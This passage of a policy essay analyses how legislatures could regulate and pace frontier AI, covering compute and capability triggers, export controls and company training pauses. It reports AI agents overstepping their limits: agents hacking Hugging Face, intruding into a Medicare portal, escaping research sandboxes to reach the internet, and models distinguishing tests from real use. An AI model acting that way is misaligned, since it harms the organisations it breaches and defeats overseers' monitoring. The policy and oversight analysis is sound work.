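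A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can discourage the company from looking for incidents, because it has nothing to report until it finds one. If companies had to notify those affected within three days of discovery, Australia would have heard in mid-August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. But the deadline would not have shortened the 58 days before that. The law therefore needs a separate duty to monitor agents, including during training and testing, and penalties for ignoring an alert.

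Companies will object that such records are expensive and reveal trade secrets. The expense is a fair concern for a small employer, which could keep only the records on reviewers and appeals. It is less serious for a frontier developer. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, plus time from Anthropic's staff. Trade secrets justify limiting what the public sees, but not what a regulator bound by confidentiality sees. The regulator could receive the full evidence, publish its conclusions and list the kinds of information it withheld, as METR did.

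Investigators also need to decide for themselves what to examine. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report therefore didn't cover May, when the agents first opened unauthorised channels, or the week in which OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

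## Making law that can act and change quickly

Evidence that people are losing control of an AI system helps only if an authority can act on it before the system changes again. The EU will have waited 80 months for the AI Act's main high-risk duties, which is too long for a regulator to wait after finding a new problem. Legislators can shorten this delay in several ways.

| Method | Stage it mainly shortens | Price |
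|---|---|---|
| Broad standards, which regulators and courts apply case by case | Drafting | Companies learn only gradually what the law requires |
| Powers delegated to an agency | Drafting | Officials make choices that legislators would otherwise make |
| Review dates and sunset clauses | Deciding | Protection can lapse because nobody renews it |
| Triggers tied to capabilities or incidents | Noticing and deciding | Somebody has to measure the trigger, and companies can game it |
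| Soft law | Drafting and phasing in | Companies can break their promises |
| Regulators that use AI | Noticing and enforcement | Officials rely on systems that make mistakes of their own |

### Broad standards

A broad standard sets an aim and leaves the details to whoever enforces it. In September 2026, US senators negotiated one such standard, a "duty of care" for the most advanced AI models. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test the products.

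A duty to take reasonable care covers models that nobody foresaw, so the legislature doesn't have to amend the law for each new product. But reporters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and developers would have the same difficulty. A developer that tests a model for two weeks before release may learn only from a court judgment years later that it should have tested for six. An agency can publish guidance to reduce the doubt, but detailed guidance needs updating as often as detailed rules do.

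Enforcing a standard case by case also means waiting for cases to clarify it. That is tolerable for defective products, where the rest of the industry learns from early lawsuits, but a government can't wait for the first AI catastrophe. The secretary's power to demand proof in advance would therefore have mattered more than the duty itself.

Broad wording fails when a new technology doesn't fit the law's basic categories. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, gives the AI Act as an example in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review). The Act's first draft sorted AI by sector of use. Even a generous reading of that text would not have produced duties based on capability, so legislators had to add a separate set of them after ChatGPT appeared.

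### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Those added duties are also the EU's main experiment in delegation. They have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require its provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

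The European Commission can update part of the EU's AI Act itself. The Act imposes stricter duties on models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that threshold by delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. This is much faster than passing new legislation, and elected bodies can still veto changes to the threshold.

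Schrepel is less impressed with delegated acts, which he considers slow and often politicised in practice. He also objects that every revision has to go through the Commission, which leaves a single institution to notice each change in the technology and decide how to respond. The scientific panel partly addresses this, since it can warn the Commission but can't make it act. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it isn't yet clear how quickly it will use them against a large company.

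### The June freeze of Anthropic's models

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly an executive can act under existing law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released earlier that week. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that another US company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which would let users access the models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

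| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain "trusted partners" and foreign employees for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | The date on which Anthropic said it would begin restoring access |

The department claimed two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Its export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

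Both grounds are open to challenge. According to Mondaq, the department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces). The department also treated remote access as an export, although it had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud was not one. A bill before Congress would grant it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. The department had also never before used a rule about particular countries as the basis for a worldwide restriction on every foreign person. A customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order, but the department withdrew it after 18 days, so a court may never rule on whether it was lawful.

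The evidence was also disputed. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge which account was right.

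The freeze ended in a bargain under which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

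This is strong evidence that governments can keep up with AI, because the response took only days and the company obeyed at once. It is weaker evidence of democratic control, because a few officials used a contested power, relied on evidence the public never saw, and settled the matter by letter.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would give such orders a proper legal basis by letting the government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

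These safeguards would add little delay, because the hearing would come after the order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A government that wanted to avoid the hearing could still use export law again by claiming a different ground, such as espionage, unless Congress explicitly prohibited this.

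### Review dates and sunset clauses

A review date requires someone to reconsider a law, while a sunset clause ends it unless the legislature renews it. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need changing. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Both reviews take little effort, but they can end in a report that nobody acts on.

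A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators to act because the law lapses if they do nothing. Who benefits from a lapse depends on which provisions expire. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI and required safety audits of the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says that the freeze and the audits would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress had deadlocked, the states would have regained their power, but the federal audits would have ended.

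If the audit requirement alone had expired, companies could have escaped it by blocking a single vote. Drafters who want to protect people should therefore let restrictions on other lawmakers expire, but keep duties on companies in force until someone replaces them. Three years is also a long time between reviews. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 500-fold in that time.

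### Designing a trigger

A trigger makes a rule apply when an event occurs, rather than on a set date. The most common trigger is the amount of computing power used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act sets this threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure.

Engineers estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations. It would face the stricter European duties but fall below the American threshold.

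The great advantage of a compute threshold is that a company knows the number of operations before training starts, and an inspector can check it. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching 10^26 would keep 50,000 chips busy for about 58 days. The run would leave many invoices and electricity bills for the inspector to examine.

But developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 10^12 for this model, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^15. If the model first works through a million tokens of reasoning and failed attempts, the answer takes 10^18. The model may now solve problems it couldn't solve before, but its training total is still 6 × 10^25, so its status under the trigger doesn't change. More efficient training has a similar effect, because next year's developers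 may reach the same ability with half the operations.

A capability trigger measures the abilities the law is meant to regulate. Suppose the duties apply once a model completes at least half of 100 hacking tasks that would each take a skilled person a day. The rule then has to specify how to run the test. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts, so the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on how many attempts it gets. Testers should allow the model as much computing power as any customer could buy, which closes the gap in the training threshold.

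The result will also be uncertain. If the model completes 46 of the 100 tasks, its true success rate probably lies between 36% and 56%. A cautious legislature can make the duties apply unless the developer shows that the rate is below 50%. In this case the duties would apply, because the range extends above 50%.

Who runs the test matters as much as its design. The developer knows best how to get the best performance from its model, but wants a low score. An independent auditor has less reason to hide a high score, unless it hopes the developer will hire it again. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the June draft would have had developers hire auditors every six months from a list of organisations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. If the Center assigned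 the auditors instead, they would have less incentive to please developers. A government institute with enough staff and full access to the model is the most independent tester.

A sensible arrangement is for the developer to run the tests and for the government to choose the tasks, keep some of them secret and rerun a random share of the tests. This would still have limits, because METR's tasks already can't reliably measure the best models, and some models can distinguish tests from real use.

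An incident trigger avoids these difficulties because regulators don't have to predict what a model might do. A rule could impose stricter duties on any developer whose agent enters an outside computer without permission. That rule would have applied to the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare portal incident. But it takes effect only after an intrusion has happened and someone has noticed it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about 58 days to notice.

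The level of harm is the hardest part to set. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. If an incident trigger required that much actual harm, neither of OpenAI's two incidents would have come close to meeting it on the known facts. A low threshold produces many false alarms but gives warning while there is still harm to prevent.

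| Trigger | Who can measure it | When it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with checks on chips and electricity | Before training ends | Gains from efficiency and from computing longer in use |
| Capability | A tester with full access to the model | Before release | Abilities that the tests don't cover or the model conceals |
| Incident | Developers and the organisations they affect | After an event | Anything that nobody has noticed or reported |

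Legislators can combine triggers, using training compute as an easy way to identify which companies must test their models, test results to determine those companies' duties, and incidents to bring in developers of any size. The effect of a trigger matters too. If capability doubles every four months, it may grow eightfold while a trigger that only opens a review waits a year for the result. If the trigger instead activates duties that the legislature has already written, and companies have 30 days to comply, capability grows about 20% in that time.

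### Adaptive regulation and legal certainty

Adaptive regulation uses triggers and review dates to build a procedure for revision into the rules themselves. When Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a pause in the AI Act, Schrepel replied that a pause only delays a rigid law and argued for adaptive regulation instead. Under his proposal, companies would report machine-readable data, and the law would have to be revised when the data passed a set threshold, such as a number of incidents or a level of compliance costs for small firms.

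The main objection is that rules officials can change at will threaten legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them. If an agency changed its testing standard every three months and developers needed five months to adapt, the developers would always be in breach. An official could also use that freedom to punish a company she disliked.

Adaptive regulation can meet this objection if the law sets out in advance how its rules will change. Developers can plan for possible changes to a standard if they know which parts are adjustable, what event starts a revision, who decides, and how long they will have to comply. The June freeze offered none of this. Anthropic had no published threshold to stay below and received no notice.

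Some provisions should not be adjustable this way. A legislature might let an agency revise the method for testing an AI system that recommends dismissals, but a worker's right to have a person decide should change only by a vote. Otherwise a rise in compliance costs, one of Schrepel's examples of a trigger, could remove a protection that people had debated and chosen.

His triggers also respond only to what regulators count. Incidents and costs are easy to count, but a gradual loss of human control may produce neither. A caseworker who has stopped reading files, for example, causes no incident and saves her employer money. For the law to react to this loss, drafters have to add other metrics, such as how well staff perform without the AI.

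### Soft law in practice

Soft law can be in place within weeks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce these commitments. A company can replace an auditor it finds inconvenient, or leave the Accord, without breaking any law.

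Voluntary commitments can still be useful as a first draft of legislation. Once six companies have appointed auditors, legislators can see what the audits involve and what they cost, and the companies can hardly claim that audits are impossible. But the Accord could also become a reason not to legislate. Two weeks before the signing, Trump had already argued that existing powers were sufficient.

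The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, shows how soft law can gain force from a statute. Companies may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the AI Act still binds them to the duties it explains. Companies that follow the code have an accepted way to show compliance. The experts who drafted it could work faster than a legislature because the Act had already set those duties.

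California's SB 813, introduced by Sen. Jerry McNerney in 2025, proposed another incentive. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and under the original bill certified developers would have had a defence against some injury lawsuits. Private certifiers could update their standards quickly, and developers would have a reason to meet them. But an injured person could lose her claim because a certifier had been too lenient, and certifiers that compete for customers have reason to be lenient. Such a scheme needs a regulator that checks the certifiers' work and can withdraw their approval.

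### Regulators that use AI

Faster rules mean more reports, tests and appeals for officials to read. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 incident reports a year, of which 100 are serious. Reading them all, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours. An AI system that flags 90% of the serious reports and 5% of the others would leave 585 to read, or about 290 hours of work.

The regulator would miss ten serious reports and would have trouble finding out. If officials reread a random 500 of the 9,415 reports that the system hadn't flagged, they would find an average of about 0.5 serious cases, so they would often find none and conclude that the system had missed nothing serious. Planting reports of known severity, as with seeded errors in human review, gives a much better estimate of how many serious reports the system misses.

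Companies may also learn to write reports that the system rates as harmless. If a regulator buys its AI from a company it supervises, its oversight of that company depends on the company's own product. Regulators can reduce both risks by changing the system without notice and using models from more than one supplier. Used in this way, AI mainly helps regulators notice problems sooner. It should not decide whom to penalise, because penalties are among the decisions that a person must answer for.

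### AI representatives that negotiate for citizens

A more radical proposal is to speed up democracy. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that institutions fail people partly because societies take years or decades to renegotiate rules, while technology evolves rapidly. They hope for, among other outcomes, democratic agents that negotiate the constraints on infrastructure in real time.

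Such agents would need information about what people want. Edelman and colleagues reject the usual method of inferring this from choices, since a person who scrolls for three hours may be addicted rather than satisfied. They also consider plain written instructions too vague for new situations, so they propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing impulses and record the reasons behind them. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. An agent could then apply those values to a question its user had never considered, and people could trace its position back to values they had endorsed.

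The approach is appealing because most citizens have no time to follow a negotiation about a power grid, while the companies on the other side have lawyers to follow it for them. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

Small errors could change collective decisions. Suppose 5,200 of a town's 10,000 residents oppose a data centre, and the agents misread 5% of residents. If the errors are random, the agents will report about 5,180 opponents, which is still a majority. If every error counts an opponent as a supporter, they will report 4,700, and the town will approve the data centre. Errors in one direction are plausible when all the agents run on the same company's model, particularly if that company wants the data centre.

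People often discover what they think by arguing with their neighbours, and they may change their minds. If agents do the arguing, even accurate ones, people may never form a view on a new question, and the agents will apply opinions that people held about something else. Elected politicians also decide matters that voters haven't considered, but voters can understand who those politicians are and remove them.

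Whether the proposal preserves agency therefore depends on what the agents are allowed to decide. Residents could vote that a data centre must cut its electricity use when supplies run short, and let agents negotiate the cuts hour by hour within published limits. The agents would then be carrying out a public decision faster than a council could. If they also decided whether to build the data centre, they would be making the residents' decision for them. A law could allow an emergency agreement between agents to take effect at once but expire after, say, 30 days unless the elected council confirmed it. The council would need to be able to reject the agreement in practice, so people must still understand the issue.

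### Delay from procedure and delay from disagreement

These methods help only if a legislature adopts them. When a bill is delayed, a drafter can look for the cause by asking whether it would pass if its chamber voted tomorrow. If so, procedure is holding it up. Otherwise, legislators disagree about the bill, and a faster procedure would only mean they reject it sooner.

The House of Representatives shows how procedure can delay legislation. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their 269-page draft on 4 June. They divided it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Even so, the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to more than one committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bills that went to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but by mid-September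 none had reached the House floor, and the House was due to sit for only one week before the elections on 3 November.

In the Senate, the obstacle was disagreement, so more days in session would have helped only if they had produced an agreement. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that negotiators differed over how far the law should go. Five days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the elections as essentially gone. By the end of the month, the talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

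It can be hard to tell whether a bill has stalled for lack of time or by political choice, because party leaders control the timetable and can blame a full calendar when they decline to schedule a vote. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reports that Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill.

Utah's frontier safety bill, HB 286, passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The order of events suggests that White House opposition killed the bill, but doesn't prove it.

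Some states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after its introduction, although Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after its introduction in March 2025, and requires developers to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before the federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These laws mainly require safety plans and incident reports, so they are easier to pass than a law that gives the government power to stop a release.

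Whether states may continue is the central dispute in Congress, and the sponsors have changed their answer twice.

| Version | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| Draft of 4 June | No state laws on how companies build AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | No new state duties on frontier developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Revision outlined on 19 November | State laws survive if they protect people more than the federal law does |

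Trahan has published only an outline of the revision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies object that a federal minimum leaves them with a different law in each state. CCIA, their trade association, estimates that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The minimum is the better design for a public that wants timely rules, because it lets the quickest legislatures respond to a new problem while Congress is still debating an earlier one.

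The midterm elections removed some of the obstacles. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The revised FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, so Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

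Democrats are also discussing how to reduce procedural delay. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Sen. John Hickenlooper wants to consolidate work on AI in one committee. Cruz replied that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense". According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House are lobbying against a similar panel there to protect their own jurisdictions.

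A new committee wouldn't settle the disagreement with the president. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill, as he suggested in September that he might, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Even if Congress fixes its committees in January, there could be no frontier AI law until a new president takes office in 2029, unless the bill's supporters win over many Republicans.

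## Slowing AI development to give institutions time

Congress may pass no frontier AI law before 2029, but institutions could still gain time if AI developed more slowly. Supporters call this pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. The forecasting group earlier published a plan that began with international coordination, but it now thinks it may be better to start with domestic rules.

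People can slow AI at several points, and each point leaves something untouched.

| What slows down | Who can slow it | How to check | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Developers, governments, suppliers of chips and computing power | Chips, electricity use and records of what the chips ran | Improvements to models that already exist |
| Research done by AI | Developers, or a government that restricts them | Logs of which model did which work | Research by people and by older models |
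| Release | Developers and governments | Anyone can see whether a product is on sale | Use inside the company |
| Adoption | Employers, hospitals, public bodies and their regulators | Contracts and records of use | Development at the frontier |

A delay in release is the easiest to check, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, considers it the realistic option. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he expects research to continue but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Delaying release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, though, because the attack happened during an internal test.

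Slowing the adoption of AI protects different people than slowing its development does. A welfare ministry that waits two years before automating its assessments keeps those decisions with its caseworkers, however fast AI laboratories move. It can do this without a treaty or an agreement between companies. The 2026 debate has mostly been about frontier development, where one company's decision can put everyone at risk.

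### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reproduced it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI research done by AI could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

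The letter therefore asks for the ability to slow down later. OpenAI endorsed it on those terms, saying that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic also endorsed it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed. A count quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and several Anthropic co-founders. This is good evidence of concern among senior staff, but because people chose whether to sign, it doesn't show what those who didn't sign think.

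Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the letter "softpedaling". The letter lists stronger security and oversight among the possible benefits of extra time, but Soares thinks neither would restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. thezvi defends the letter's vague wording because it let people with different fears support the same request.

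Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. His plan has three steps:

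1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step needs governments partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, also named antitrust as an obstacle. A government could remove that obstacle by ordering the slowdown itself or by exempting a specific safety agreement.

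Amodei hopes that pacing AI development will gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He wants this time mainly for research on making AI systems behave as intended, but also for public deliberation. He stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law to slow AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the law's main elements: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, safety thresholds companies must meet before going further, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model may help develop its successors.

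The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a system able to design its own successor without people has not yet arrived and "is not inevitable". Anthropic has begun to apply its own waiting period, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that it lasts only 14 days. It also exempts safety research.

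Suppose each model takes 120 days to build with the help of the one before. Under such a limit, a 14-day wait makes that cycle about 12% longer, and a 90-day wait 75% longer. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the 14-day wait adds 47% and the 90-day wait makes the cycle four times as long. However fast the models become, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The limit therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

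A developer could weaken the rule by dividing one large advance into small updates, none of which counts as a new frontier model. It could also classify useful research as safety work. The rule therefore needs definitions of "new frontier model" and "safety work" that an inspector can apply.

Others want a complete stop. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes companies can build them safely. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never says whether he would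 want a pause that included every relevant country. The omission matters because an agreement with China could address his concern about authoritarian states without changing his view on safety.

### How much time a slowdown would gain

Suppose a legislature takes three years to pass a law. If AI capability doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in that period and grows about 500-fold. If a slowdown stretches the doubling time to eight months, capability doubles only 4.5 times and grows about 23-fold. Without a slowdown, the legislature would have to finish in 18 months to limit growth to the same amount. With both the slowdown and the 18-month process, capability would double 2.25 times and grow less than fivefold.

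These figures describe the goal, but nobody knows which rule would lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight, because developers with less computing power may put more effort into using it efficiently.

Amodei's extra year or two would add to whatever time legislators already have. In September he warned that a misaligned swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months. If that is the deadline, an extra 24 months would give legislators 30 to 36 months. That is long enough for a law like New York's RAISE Act, which took 22 months, or California's SB 53, which took about a year, but not for one like the EU AI Act, which took 40 months to enter into force.

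A slowdown of this length therefore helps a legislature that passes a narrow law or already has a draft, but it is too short for one that starts from nothing and tries to regulate every use of AI at once.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026, usually for days or weeks.

| Pause | Scope | Length | Reason | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
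| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model had critical hacking ability | OpenAI's statement |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Part of a review of security and alignment | Anthropic's statement |
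| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | An agent in training gained limited internet access | OpenAI's statement |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | No end date reported in September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Press reports, and anyone can see whether the model is on sale |
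| Anthropic, November | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Better security and alignment, with no incident as the trigger | Anthropic's statement |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's August pause in training as a chance to test its defences and monitor more of its training. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August.

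Some of the new safeguards also slow development after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. Lasting requirements like these may do more for safety than a two-week pause followed by a return to the old methods.

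The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause ended on 1 October. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and the company repaired the flaws. This is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful if a developer spends it looking for particular faults. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the restart to 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. A legislator who relied on the announcement of the pause could have spent three weeks believing that training was still paused.

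The information on GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

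Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that companies commit to a speed limit but be allowed to exceed it if they would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. But when competition is close, this exception applies almost all the time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If each company also considers itself the most cautious, none of them has to slow down.

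Anthropic's November delay shows that a company may slow down without being required to. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and has promised to extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. Six weeks is less than 4% of the time legislators took to pass the AI Act. The delay also didn't stop Anthropic from releasing two finished products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same month, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. The company has since paused further general releases of frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

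### Verifying a slowdown

A complete stop is easier to verify than a slowdown. If a data centre may not train AI at all, an inspector can look for chips that are running. If it may train at half the usual pace, the same chips can legally serve customers, test safety or train a smaller model. All of these activities use electricity, so the inspector needs records of each job and a way to confirm that the records are genuine.

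Research is even harder to verify, because a better training method may begin as a few pages of code. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, someone has to know when the company finished a model and which tasks it performed afterwards, and then judge whether those tasks were safety work.

Evaluators inside a company are the most promising answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' at Anthropic since mid-October. Based on LinkedIn's employee count from July, that is more than 900 employees per evaluator, in addition to tens of thousands of AI agents. The evaluators can investigate suspicious cases but can't watch everything.

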